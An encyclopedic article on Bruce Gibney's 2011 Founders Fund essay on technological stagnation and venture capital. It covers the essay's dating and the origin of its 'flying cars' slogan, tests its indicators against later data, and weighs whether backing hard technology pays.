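# "What Happened to the Future?": the Founders Fund essay on technological stagnation and venture capital

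## The essay, its author and the flying cars line

*What Happened to the Future?* is an essay on technology and venture capital that Founders Fund, an investment firm in San Francisco, published on its website in 2011. Bruce Gibney, then a partner at the firm, wrote it. He argued that technology outside computing and communications had fallen well short of what people in the 1960s expected, and that venture capital had lost money since 1999 because it stopped backing difficult technology. He argued that investors should go back to hard scientific and engineering problems. Founders Fund lists the essay in its site menu as "Manifesto".

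The essay is far less well known than the line that accompanied it, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Twitter then limited posts to 140 characters. Writers usually credit the line to Peter Thiel, the firm's best-known founder. His own writings on technological stagnation overlap with the essay but are separate from it.

### How a venture capital fund works

Venture capital is investment in young private companies in exchange for shares. A firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals. The firm's own partners choose the companies, buy the stakes and often sit on the boards. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so investors may wait years for a return, until a larger company buys the start-up or it lists its shares on a stock exchange. The firm's partners collect an annual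 fee and keep part of any profit, commonly about a fifth.

In the essay, Gibney describes a venture fund's usual results as a few runaway hits, some smaller successes and a lot of failures. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve fail outright, seven return what they cost, and one returns forty times its cost. The fund ends with $235 million, $200 million of it from one company. Without that company, investors would get back only $35 million. A partner who turns down the one great success may therefore lose the fund's whole profit, far more than the $5 million lost by backing a failure.

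Gibney writes that partners conventionally contribute only 1% of a fund's capital, while those at Founders Fund contribute about 20%. He offers this as a reason to believe that the firm cares about the answer to the question in his title.

### Founders Fund and Gibney in 2011

Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, who had worked together at the online payments company PayPal, started Founders Fund in 2005. They raised $50 million that year, $220 million in 2007 and $250 million in 2010. Sean Parker, co-founder of the music-sharing service Napster and first president of Facebook, joined them in 2006. Thiel's reputation rested largely on an investment he made before the firm existed. According to *No Death, No Taxes*, George Packer's profile of him for *The New Yorker*, Thiel lent Mark Zuckerberg half a million dollars in 2004 and later converted the loan into about 7% of Facebook.

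By 2011 the firm's portfolio included the rocket company SpaceX, the data-analysis company Palantir, the music service Spotify and many consumer websites, including social media. On 23 July that year a user called clay posted a link to the essay on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The portfolio was one of the first things that commenters argued about in clay's thread, *What Happened to the Future?* (2011). One complained that the firm's website listed 22 consumer internet companies, against one or two in the other categories. Another replied with a list of ten companies that did not fit the complaint, among them SpaceX, the robot maker RoboTex and Halcyon Molecular, a start-up that hoped to cure ageing. Gibney took many of his examples of good practice from companies in which the firm or its partners had a stake.

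The essay also came out between two rounds of fundraising. In *Sean Parker's 'new' role at Founders Fund*, Dan Primack (2011) reported in early December that the firm had just closed its fourth fund at $625 million, more than its first three funds combined. There is no evidence that the essay brought in any of that money, though one irritated commenter on Hacker News already saw it as self-serving publicity.

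Gibney came to the firm through his friendship with Howery. According to a 2012 profile in the trade journal AVCJ, the two were roommates at Stanford University, and Howery introduced him to Thiel. Gibney also wrote a column for the student newspaper that Thiel had founded. He advised Howery to take a job at a bank rather than join Thiel's new company, Confinity, but Howery joined it anyway. Gibney and his parents invested in Confinity, which became PayPal, while he was still a student. He then went to law school and worked as a securities litigator. eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002. Gibney later said, half in jest, that the investment had trained him for venture capital, because he had given money to clever people, done nothing, and seen it turn out well.

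After the sale, Gibney joined Clarium Capital, Thiel's investment firm, where he reviewed possible investments, including Facebook. *AVCJ* reported that he moved to Founders Fund soon after it opened, but his own biography, Big Think's *Bruce Gibney*, says he first consulted for the firm and others. As a partner, he focused on companies past their earliest stage and ran the firm's non-investment operations. He left in December 2012, weeks after telling *AVCJ* that he wanted to keep investing for as long as he could.

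### Date, authorship and versions

The online encyclopedia entry *Founders Fund* and other accounts that follow the same text date the essay to 2017, which is six years too late. The Hacker News thread shows that the essay was online in July 2011, and Packer described it in *The New Yorker* that November. The Finch and Pea's *Will the future run out of technology?* (2014) quotes it and names Gibney. In 2017, Axios' *Silicon Valley fixated on sci fi* placed the firm's flying cars line "back in 2011". The essay's wording also supports the earlier date. Gibney writes that with the last Space Shuttle flight the United States "will be" unable to put a person into orbit, and that flight landed on 21 July 2011, two days before the thread began.

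The page now on the firm's website is a revised edition. One of its charts compares the power of computer processors with the productivity of workers, and the latest processors on it are Intel's Xeon Phi, released in 2012, and Oracle's Sparc M7, released in 2015. Somebody at the firm therefore reworked the chart, or at least its labels, years after Gibney wrote the text. A relaunch of the page around 2017 would explain the mistaken later date, but that is a guess.

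The prose seems to have changed much less. Readers in 2011 complained bitterly about the page's slow scrolling and broken PDF button, and one of them copied the opening into clay's thread. The copied paragraphs match the current ones almost word for word, but the footnotes differ. The current page includes a passage about the partners' own money that is missing from the copied text. It comes directly after a stray number 1 in the body and looks like a misplaced footnote. The copied text also has a note numbered 2 after the claim that the bottom half of the industry had earned nothing or lost money for a decade. The current page has no note there, although Gibney's argument relies heavily on that claim.

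The essay's current page ends with the line "Written by Bruce Gibney". It is less clear whether readers saw a byline in 2011, since the commenters on Hacker News talked about Thiel and never mentioned Gibney. By January 2013 Salim Virani, in *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters*, was correcting people who thought Thiel was the author. The essay refers to Thiel in the third person, which supports the correction. Gibney also made one of its central points elsewhere, when he told Big Think that investors looking for ideas should consider technologies from the past 30 or 40 years that never earned a return but have no technical reason to fail. Gibney's authorship is well established, but the essay says "we" throughout, and how much his partners contributed is unknown.

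### Where the slogan came from

The flying cars line is harder to trace because it does not appear in the body of the essay, which mentions neither flying cars nor Twitter. The line does not appear anywhere on the current page.

Several people who saw the 2011 page describe the line as a kind of heading. Packer writes that the manifesto begins with it, and one commenter in July 2011 linked to a real flying car, describing the link as relevant only to the "sub-title". But another commenter in the same thread copied the essay's opening, which goes from the title to the introduction without the slogan. Most likely the line stood apart from the main text, perhaps in a graphic or on a cover screen. MIT Technology Review called the line the firm's motto in October 2012, and Fortune called it the firm's tag line in 2014.

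Sources differ on whether to credit the line to Thiel or Gibney. Digitopoly's *Of flying cars and tweets* (2013) attributes it to "a provocative piece" by Thiel, mistaking him for the essay's author. Dan Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* also quotes it as Thiel's, while Digital Tonto's *Why 140 Characters Are Better Than A Flying Car* (2013) credits Gibney. None of the three gives an occasion on which either man first said it.

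The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Thiel certainly held both of the ideas in the slogan. In an undated speech quoted by the blog Balloon Juice, he listed flying cars among the things that science fiction had led people to expect, and he told Packer that Twitter would give five hundred people secure jobs but might do little for living standards. The evidence for Gibney is the style of the essay, which contains a joke with the same structure: "Instead of Captain Kirk and the USS Enterprise, we got the Priceline Negotiator". (The actor William Shatner played both the starship captain and the Negotiator, a character in advertisements for a travel website.) Gibney could therefore have written the slogan, but he could equally have been repeating a line already circulating in the office. The evidence supports crediting the slogan to Founders Fund, but not to a particular person there.

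The wording has changed as well. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, the interviewer said to Thiel that "we were promised flying cars". This slightly changes the meaning, since "promised" suggests that someone broke their word, while "wanted" leaves open whose fault it was. People also adapt the line to new targets. Bloomberg View's *No Flying Cars, but the Future Is Bright* (2012) traces a *Technology Review* cover back to the slogan. On the cover, the astronaut Buzz Aldrin complains of getting Facebook instead of Mars colonies.

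Gibney is largely positive about the internet, although readers who know only the slogan will expect an attack on it. He calls the internet one of the most revolutionary technologies ever developed, dismisses the idea that investors have exhausted it, and defends Facebook and Amazon as companies that solved difficult technical problems.

### The argument in six steps

Stripped of its illustrations, the reasoning in Gibney's essay runs as follows.

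1. Venture capital earned good returns from the 1960s to the 1990s and then stopped doing so. Since 1999 the industry's mean and median returns have been negative, with only a handful of funds doing very well. Gibney's figures do not sit together perfectly: in one passage the bottom half of the industry has flat or negative returns, in another the bottom 80% is losing money.

2. Over the same period, investors changed what they bought. Earlier funds backed semiconductors, then computers, then biotechnology and networking, at a time when nobody could be sure that the products would work. When Genentech started in 1976, the technique of recombinant DNA was less than five years old, and no established company expected a start-up to manufacture insulin with it. In the late 1990s money moved from such transformational companies, which develop a major new technology, to incremental ones, which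 slightly improve what exists, and to firms with "fake problems", such as Kozmo.com, which delivered snacks to offices. The stock market bubble made this profitable for a few years. Many investors kept the habit after the bubble burst.

3. The change in what they bought caused the fall in returns. Gibney considers the obvious alternative, a bad decade for the economy, and rejects it on the grounds that venture capital had done well through good and bad times for forty years and that the top fifth of the industry still did. He adds a point about timing. An investor in Intel had decades in which to sell at a profit, but an investor in the online grocer Webvan had months and needed luck.

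4. Plenty of real technology is left to develop. Much of what people foresaw in the 1960s never arrived, in part because it never received the steady funding that went to electronics. Gibney goes through five sectors: aerospace and transportation, biotechnology, advanced machines and software (including robotics and artificial intelligence), energy, and the internet. His wishes include cheaper rocket launches, a more systematic way of discovering drugs, low-priced robots that can do more than one job, and energy that costs less than the conventional kind.

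5. A fund should therefore put substantially all of its money into very ambitious companies. Modest companies attract too many investors, which pushes up the price of their shares, and an easy product has no technical barrier to keep competitors out. Hard problems also draw the best engineers. Gibney looks for companies that are unpopular and difficult to assess, that would own something extraordinarily valuable if they succeeded, and that carry technology risk, meaning the chance that the product cannot be made to work, as long as the risk is not insurmountable. He would also leave the founders in charge. Founders Fund, he writes, had never removed one.

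6. Nobody knows yet whether this works. Venture investments take many years to mature, the industry is secretive, and too many other things affect the outcome. Gibney thinks the data show that the usual approach fails, and he believes that his own should do better, but he concedes that the firm has "no direct evidence" for it. SpaceX, he points out, failed with three launches before the fourth succeeded, and he puts Founders Fund in the same position as the companies it backs: "you have to run the experiment."

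## Has technology outside computing stalled?

Gibney's case rests on the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress in most technologies other than computing and communications has slowed since about 1970. Someone who accepts the thesis can still agree that aircraft, medicines and power stations have improved since then, because it concerns only how fast they improved.

Writers often conflate the stagnation thesis with other claims. The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation*, for example, includes "scientific, technological, and economic progress" in one definition. But incomes may grow more slowly because fewer people join the workforce or because schooling stops expanding, even while technology advances as fast as before. Each researcher may produce less without slowing total progress, if the number of researchers rises fast enough. And the forecasts of the 1960s may have failed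 because the forecasting was poor rather than because technology slowed.

Gibney starts with past forecasts. In the text on the Founders Fund site, he recalls the Ford Nucleon, an atom-powered concept car from 1958, and the space travel and thinking computers that Arthur C. Clarke imagined in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. He argues that neither seemed absurd at the time, since the first atomic submarine and the Apollo programme had arrived very quickly. Yet he writes that much of what seemed futuristic then "remains futuristic now". He infers from these failed forecasts that technology has slowed, which follows only if the forecasters were right about both physics and demand. The Nucleon is a bad example because no car could have carried the shielding a reactor needs, and Gibney himself calls it a marketing gimmick. His thesis therefore has to rest on his measurements for each sector.

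### The essay's indicators, then and now

Launch costs supported the essay's thesis for four decades but no longer do. Gibney puts the cost of reaching orbit at about $19,000 per kilogram, a price that had "hardly changed since the 1960s". This was sound as an average. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) that launches between 1970 and 2000 cost about $18,500 per kilogram, though the Space Shuttle cost nearly three times as much. By 2025 SpaceX charged roughly $70 million for a Falcon 9 rocket, which lifts about 17.5 tonnes when its booster returns for reuse. That is $4,000 per kilogram for a customer who fills the rocket. Operators of small satellites sharing a flight paid about $6,500 per kilogram. After inflation, prices have fallen by 75 to 85%, a little short of the tenfold drop that Gibney expected from SpaceX.

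Gibney's chart shows journey times between New York and London falling from the steamship *Great Western* to Concorde, then rising again with the Boeing 787. Concorde took about three and a half hours, and today's airliners take about seven. Gibney was right about this in 2011 and still is, since no supersonic airliner carries passengers, although the start-up Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025.

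The chart tracks the fastest scheduled service, which few people could afford. In her Bloomberg View column, the journalist Virginia Postrel argued against Gibney that cheap flights let far more people fly, so the average speed at which someone travels over a lifetime can rise even if the fastest vehicle gets no faster. Gibney had cited the "cheap flight to Cabo" as a disappointment. Judged by access, cheap flights are one of the larger improvements of the period, but the top speed of aircraft did stop rising.

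Gibney complains that companies introduce too few new drugs and that each costs more to get approved. The first complaint was fair at the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 21 new drugs in 2010, compared with an average of about 26 a year over the previous quarter-century, but it approved 50 in 2024. The complaint about cost has held up better. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. A follow-up that Scannell co-wrote in 2020 found that the decline stopped around 2010, but companies have regained little of the lost efficiency.

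Gibney also calls genetic sequencing slow, inaccurate and ruinously expensive, but that description was already becoming outdated. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001, $10,000 in 2011 and $500 in 2022. Life expectancy, another of his measures, has barely risen in the United States, from 78.7 years in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024. Drug overdoses and the Covid-19 pandemic explain much of this weak growth, so life expectancy is a poor guide to progress in medical technology.

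The chart plots processor power against worker productivity, but processor power is only one input to productivity. Computers are a small part of what most firms spend, so nobody should expect output per worker to double whenever the number of transistors on a chip does. Gibney partly admits this when he calls the productivity statistics "wildly overdetermined", meaning that too many causes affect them. He also says that the effect of computing is hard to detect, but this overlooks the years from 1995 to 2004, when US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year. That was roughly twice the rate of the two decades before, and economists credit computers with much of the difference. Growth then fell back to about 1.5% until 2019 and has been about 2% since.

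His figures on robots were partly wrong. He writes that the world had fewer than a million industrial robots, most of them in Japan. The International Federation of Robotics counted slightly over a million in 2010, fewer than a third of them in Japan. By 2024 it counted about 4.7 million, including about 2 million in China.

The essay has aged worst on energy. Gibney was right that real energy prices had been rising. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, averaged about $111 a barrel in 2011, and Fortune's *Thiel vs Schmidt the fireworks fly* (2012) shows Thiel still complaining of a "catastrophic failure of energy innovation" the following summer. But hydraulic fracturing was already raising American oil and gas output, and Brent averaged about $69 in 2025, less than half the 2011 price after inflation.

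Gibney wanted energy sources that were as good as conventional ones, cheaper, and available at scale. He wrote that wind and solar could not meet that standard because of their "physical limitations". The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell from about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, while the cost from new onshore wind farms fell from about 11 cents to 3.4 cents. In most places, both are now cheaper than new coal and gas plants. Together they supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024.

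Gibney still has a point about quality, because those prices leave out the cost of storage or backup for when there is too little sun or wind. Battery prices have dropped by about 90% since 2010, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. American households have also seen little benefit. They paid about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2011 and 17 in 2025, which is about the same after inflation. But Gibney's firm prediction about cost was wrong, because manufacturers kept making small improvements to an old technology in ever larger factories, the kind of progress he thought least of.

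### Thiel's inference from incomes

Thiel made a broader argument in *The End of the Future*, which *National Review* published in October 2011, about ten weeks after the essay appeared. Pollack quotes it at length in *Whither Hence?*, a sceptical but sympathetic blog post. Thiel uses several of the essay's indicators, including travel speed and energy, but turns to economic statistics because he recognises that progress is hard to measure field by field.

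He reasons that technological progress should make people more prosperous, though other factors may offset it. So if economic gains have been small, "then perhaps so has scientific and technological progress." He calls the stagnation of real wages and incomes since 1973 the most important economic development of recent times, and suggests that gains in computing and failures in energy roughly cancelled each other out.

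The inference is reasonable but weak as proof. It holds only if the other factors are small, and Thiel mentions them only in brackets. He treats expensive oil as a failure of innovation, but in the 1973 oil shock Arab producers cut supply for political reasons. His evidence also concerns typical workers' earnings, which can stagnate while technology raises total output if most of the gain goes to people at the top. Inequality in the United States rose sharply over these decades.

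Thiel later gave more precise figures in a talk quoted in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* He said average American incomes rose 350% after inflation between 1932 and 1972 but only 22% between 1972 and 2012. Official data do not support that contrast. Real output per person, calculated from US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, rose about 290% in the first period and about 100% in the second.

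Thiel's second number looks like a median, the income of the household in the middle, rather than an average. The economist Tyler Cowen had written in January 2011 that median family income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 and then rose only 22% by 2004. If Thiel took his figure from there or from a similar series, he compared an average with a median. His starting year also makes the slowdown look larger, since 1932 was close to the bottom of the Great Depression. Measured from 1929, output per person grew by about 2.4% a year until 1972 and about 1.8% a year over the following forty years. That slowdown matters a lot over a lifetime, but it is much smaller than a fall from 350% to 22%.

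### What economists have measured

Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, is a closer measure of technological progress than income. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* puts its American growth rate at 1.9% a year in the 1960s, 0.9% in the 1970s, 1.1% in the 1980s, 1.3% in the 1990s and 0.7% in the 2000s. These figures show a clear drop around 1970 and a partial recovery during the computer boom.

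Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, covers a longer period in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He finds that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6% from 1970 to 2014. He argues that the middle of the twentieth century was exceptional because electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern chemicals spread through the economy together, which could happen only once. Cowen similarly argues in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that Americans had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, mass schooling and a few great inventions.

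These numbers cover the whole economy, including computing, so they cannot show which technologies slowed. Total factor productivity also reflects bad management, misallocated capital and errors in the data. Works in Progress' *There was no great stagnation* (2022) focuses on those errors, arguing that official statistics miss many of the benefits of information technology, much of which is free to use. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, had tested that idea in 2017. He estimated that US output in 2015 was about $2.7 trillion lower than it would have been without the productivity slowdown after 2004, and found that estimates of the unmeasured benefits fell far short of that sum. Mismeasurement probably makes the slowdown look worse than it is, but does not fully account for it.

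*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It estimates that since the 1930s the effective number of researchers in the United States has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, which leaves growth at a little over half its earlier rate. Thiel roughly estimates that the world has 100 times as many scientists as in 1920, so if progress is no faster, each must be about 99% less productive. This is closer to the paper's estimate, a fall of about 98%, than his income figures are to the official ones.

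The paper's most telling case is computer chips. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore collapsed, but chipmakers hired enough researchers to keep up the pace, and everyone agrees that the field did not stagnate. Falling output per researcher makes progress more expensive, but progress slows only when spending doesn't rise to match.

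### Why progress might have slowed

Gibney blames a lack of investment and says little about government. He comes closest to the subject in a passage on the FDA, which approved important drugs quickly in the 1980s under pressure from AIDS campaigners but, according to Gibney, later stopped doing so. But he also notes that investors put a lot of money into clean energy and earned poor returns, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

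Thiel puts more weight on regulation and culture. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he prefers a "nurture" explanation, that people became risk-averse and science became bureaucratic, to a "nature" explanation, that the easy discoveries have run out. His example is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 1950s and 1960s, he says, it was one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money, before formal applications and peer review pushed out the eccentrics. In medicine, he would drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither doctors nor patients know who receives the real drug. But he also credits government with the Manhattan Project and Apollo in *The End of the Future*.

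Thiel's account of nuclear power is the most original part of his argument and the least reliable. He argues that regulators turned against reactors after India used transferred technology to build the bomb it tested in 1974. He says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from the late 1970s, exists mainly to prevent proliferation, and has approved basically no designs in almost fifty years. In fact, the commission opened in January 1975 and has certified several designs since the 1990s, including one now running at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. American reactors are slow and expensive to build, but Thiel offers no evidence that a hidden fear of proliferation is the reason.

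The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey has an explanation that partly overlaps with Thiel's. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting known technologies and catching up with technological leaders, while decentralised systems are better at finding new approaches. If so, a country that organised itself to mass-produce the inventions of 1900 might struggle to replace them.

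These explanations are hard to separate because most of them predict the same pattern. Computing had few regulators, but it also had components that engineers could keep shrinking, whereas aeroplane seats have to fit people. Chips support the "nature" side, since research productivity fell steeply there even without a regulator like the FDA. Rockets support the other side, because launch prices stayed flat for decades and then dropped once a new company tried reusable boosters, so physics had not been the obstacle. The answer probably differs by industry, and Thiel calls the causes "over-determined".

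### Gans, Postrel and Andreessen

The economist Joshua Gans questioned whether people wanted flying cars. In a Digitopoly post, he argued that people want to travel faster, and that flying cars would not achieve this in a crowded city. They would be more useful in thinly populated areas, and their absence even there suggested to him that demand was weak. He also argued that Twitter was rarer and more important than it looked, because it was a new communications protocol that let people send messages without naming a recipient. A defender of the slogan can give up the flying car and keep the complaint, because Gans grants that people would like faster travel, and they did not get it. His defence of Twitter also concerns communications, which the stagnation thesis exempts. And flying cars could be absent because they are dangerous, noisy and expensive, even if people would want a good version.

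Postrel's first column listed advances that nobody in the 1960s had thought to promise, including laparoscopic surgery, home pregnancy tests, bar codes and shipping containers. She agreed that political barriers had made it harder to innovate with atoms than with bits. In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, Postrel (2014) then disputed the idea that mid-century Americans were confident about technology. In 1961, *Time* magazine warned that automation would destroy jobs, and at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured threatening or out-of-control computers. The month of the Moon landing was the only time a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost.

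This weakens Thiel's cultural explanation more than the thesis. The country reached the Moon despite its anxiety, so anxiety alone cannot have stopped progress later. Postrel's best evidence is the management writer Peter Drucker's complaint in 1967 that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913. By Gordon's figures, Drucker wrote this near the end of the fastest half-century of productivity growth in American history. If he could miss that growth, people's impressions of stagnation in any period, including 2011, deserve little weight.

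Marc Andreessen, who co-developed an early web browser and became a venture capitalist, debated Thiel at the Milken Institute in 2013. According to Vator, Thiel opened by saying that the iPhone had as much computing power as the Apollo missions, and that people used it to throw Angry Birds at pigs while riding a nineteenth-century subway. Andreessen expected software to automate and eventually dominate most other industries, according to GuruFocus' *Milken Institute 2013 in tech we trust*. If he was right, progress in computing would spread to everything else, and computing would not remain an exception for long. The best reply was that forty years of better computers had produced only one decade of fast productivity growth. Driverless taxis, the kind of automation Andreessen had in mind, now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the national statistics do not yet show a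 comparable change.

### Does artificial intelligence end the stagnation?

Some critics of Thiel expected the next leap to come after a pause. Pollack compared a major invention to newly opened land, which settlers fill quickly at first and then more slowly until somebody finds new land. Andy Kessler, a former hedge fund manager, told Thiel in the Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel and Andy Kessler on the state of technology and innovation* (2013) that innovation comes in waves and that another was close. Gibney had listed the lack of general artificial intelligence as a disappointment, and thought that powerful AI would be one of the most important and lucrative advances in history.

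AI has since produced results that would have been startling in 2011. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI, after mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years. In the same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. These results weaken the case that discoveries must keep getting harder, because AI may supply research effort far more cheaply than universities can train people.

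The economy has changed little by comparison. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. That figure reflects spending on construction and equipment, not workers producing more with AI. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI can succeed in mathematics before it has much effect on the economy, because a proof is complete once someone has checked it, while a new drug still needs years of trials and a new reactor needs a site, a licence and a builder. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so a short delay is weak evidence for or against later gains from AI. The essay's thesis concerns technology outside computing, so success in mathematics and software does not yet contradict it.

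Thiel has not declared the stagnation over. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that AI was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, and that he was unsure it would be enough. In the *Salient* interview he says universities contributed shockingly little to the "AI revolution", and he places his hopes in private companies. His most recent reported remarks concern regulation. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes closed-door lectures in Nashville in September and October in which he accused Obama and the Pope of using public anxiety about AI to make themselves popular. The underlying worry, as a critic in *Commonweal* summarises it, is that AI may be the last chance to escape stagnation and that a "globalist left" may block it in the name of safety.

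This makes it hard to use AI to test Thiel's version of the thesis, since he could blame regulators if the gains never came. Comparing industries would be a fairer test. If AI soon raises productivity in accounting and software but not in drugs, energy or construction, then trials, permits and physical limits are more likely to be the obstacles. If accounting and software also show little gain, it will be much harder to blame regulation.

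## Does backing hard technical problems pay?

Even if technological progress has slowed, funding difficult technology may be a poor way to make money. Gibney's advice works only if a turn towards easy companies caused venture capital's losses after 1999, and if ambitious companies are better investments than modest ones. Their advantage must also be large enough to justify putting nearly all of a fund into them.

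### Why venture returns fell

Gibney was right that returns fell. *Private Equity Performance* (2014), by Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan, compared the returns of American venture funds with what investors would have earned by putting the same sums into the S&P 500, an index of large companies, on the same dates. Venture funds raised in the 1990s paid about twice as much as the index on average, while those raised in the 2000s paid about a tenth less.

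His two figures for how much of the industry lost money, half and 80%, are harder to defend. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity that invests in venture funds, reported in 2012 that 62 of its 100 funds had failed to beat the stock market after fees. A fund can trail the market without losing money, so 80% is almost certainly too high. Half is plausible for the worst years.

His explanation of the fall has a problem, which he partly admits. In the text on the Founders Fund site, he writes that the "ultimately worthless" companies of the late 1990s produced "the best returns in the industry's history". Investors therefore made their largest gains and some of their largest losses on the same kind of company within a few years, depending mainly on whether they sold before or after the crash of 2000.

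The rival explanation is that too much money chased too few good companies. American venture funds raised about $10 billion in 1995 and about $100 billion in 2000. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000) that when inflows to venture funds doubled, the prices funds paid for start-up shares rose by between 7% and 21%, with no sign that the companies went on to do better. Harris and his co-authors also found that funds raised in years of heavy fundraising earned less.

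Investments in hard technology offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. If easy companies caused the losses, investors who crowded into difficult ones should have avoided them, but they lost money too. Between 1977 and 1984, venture firms put almost $400 million into 43 disk drive makers, according to William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson's *Capital Market Myopia* (1985). Drives were real technology and demand was growing, but the industry could not support 43 manufacturers, and share prices collapsed. This happened during the forty years in which Gibney says venture capital did well through good times and bad.

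Clean energy investments also did poorly. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2017), by Benjamin Gaddy and colleagues, estimates that venture firms invested more than $25 billion in the field from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. Companies developing new materials, chemicals and processes did worst. Gibney blamed clean energy companies for trying to be almost as good as conventional power when they needed to be much better. He could also answer that both fields had become fashionable, and the first of his four marks of a promising company is that it is not popular. That is a fair reply, but it means avoiding popular fields matters at least as much as choosing hard problems.

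Venture capital returns later recovered without the shift toward hard technical problems that the essay recommended. Funds raised around 2010 did far better than those raised around 2000, and much of their success came from Internet and software companies such as Uber, Airbnb and WhatsApp.

### Why investors prefer software

Investors have a respectable reason for preferring software, although Gibney calls the investments he dislikes cynical. They can find out early, and for little money, whether a product is wanted. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), by Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, examines what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. Web start-ups no longer had to buy servers before testing demand for their products. In the fields that benefited most, investors began giving small sums to many inexperienced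 founders and dropping most of them after seeing how they did. Money shifted towards ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply, and complex technologies received a smaller share.

An early test limits an investor's loss. If $500,000 is enough to learn that an app will fail, the investor doesn't have to spend the next $20 million. A drug company may have to spend the $20 million before it learns anything, as Gibney complains in his section on biotechnology. The cloud came too late to explain the poor returns of funds raised in 1999, but it helps explain why investors kept investing in software afterwards.

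In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Nanda accept part of Gibney's complaint. They argue that venture capital suits only a narrow range of inventions, and that a small number of investors decide which ones get money. Society may therefore need more hard technology than venture funds can profitably supply. Gibney assumes that the interests of investors and society coincide when he calls his method "the shortest route to social value".

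### Price, rivals, talent and founders

Gibney expects ambitious companies to be cheap because other investors avoid them. His example of an overpriced favourite was Groupon, a website selling discount vouchers, which did lose more than 90% of its value in the ten years after it listed its shares in November 2011. But investors can also avoid a company because it is bad. Showing that they underprice hard technology would require comparing the returns on all such companies, including the failures, and Gibney has no such figures.

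He also argues that a hard problem keeps competitors out. It does keep out amateurs, but his own history of the chip industry suggests that it offers less protection against other experts. Shockley Semiconductor, Fairchild and Intel all solved roughly the same technical problems, he writes, but only Intel truly prospered, because the other two had poor managers.

The claim about talent has some support. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that employers who let them publish research could pay them considerably less. People evidently give up money for interesting work, but the study doesn't show whether they give up enough to cover the extra cost of a rocket company.

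Gibney's advice to leave founders in charge is more doubtful. He writes that venture firms remove about half of founders from the chief executive's job within three years, and that in his firm's data, keeping good founders is linked to higher returns. But investors mostly replace the founders of companies already in trouble, so those companies would do worse on average even if the replacement helped. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Ewens and Matt Marx tried to correct for this by using changes in state laws that made it easier or harder to hire outside executives. Companies that replaced their founders did worse in a simple comparison, but after accounting for the companies' existing problems, the paper found that replacing founders improved results.

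### An invented example of bold and modest bets

One of the essay's headings is "Swinging For The Fences Is Probably Less Risky Than People Think". An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose two funds each make twenty equal investments, which succeed or fail independently. The modest fund has a 40% chance of tripling its money on each investment, and the bold fund has a 5% chance of making sixty times its money. Failed investments are worth nothing.

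| | Modest | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.2 times the money | 3 times the money |
| Chance that one fund loses money | 25% | 36% |
| Chance that one fund loses everything | under 0.01% | 36% |
| Chance that ten such funds together lose money | about 2.5% | about 1% |

The bold fund has a better average return but is riskier on its own. It either finds a winner or loses everything, and the chance that all twenty of its companies fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. A pension fund that spreads its money over ten bold funds is much safer, and is less likely to lose money than if it had chosen ten modest ones. Gibney's heading can therefore be right for a large investor even if it is wrong for a partner whose career depends on one fund. A market crash that hit all the companies together would make both kinds of fund riskier than the figures in the table.

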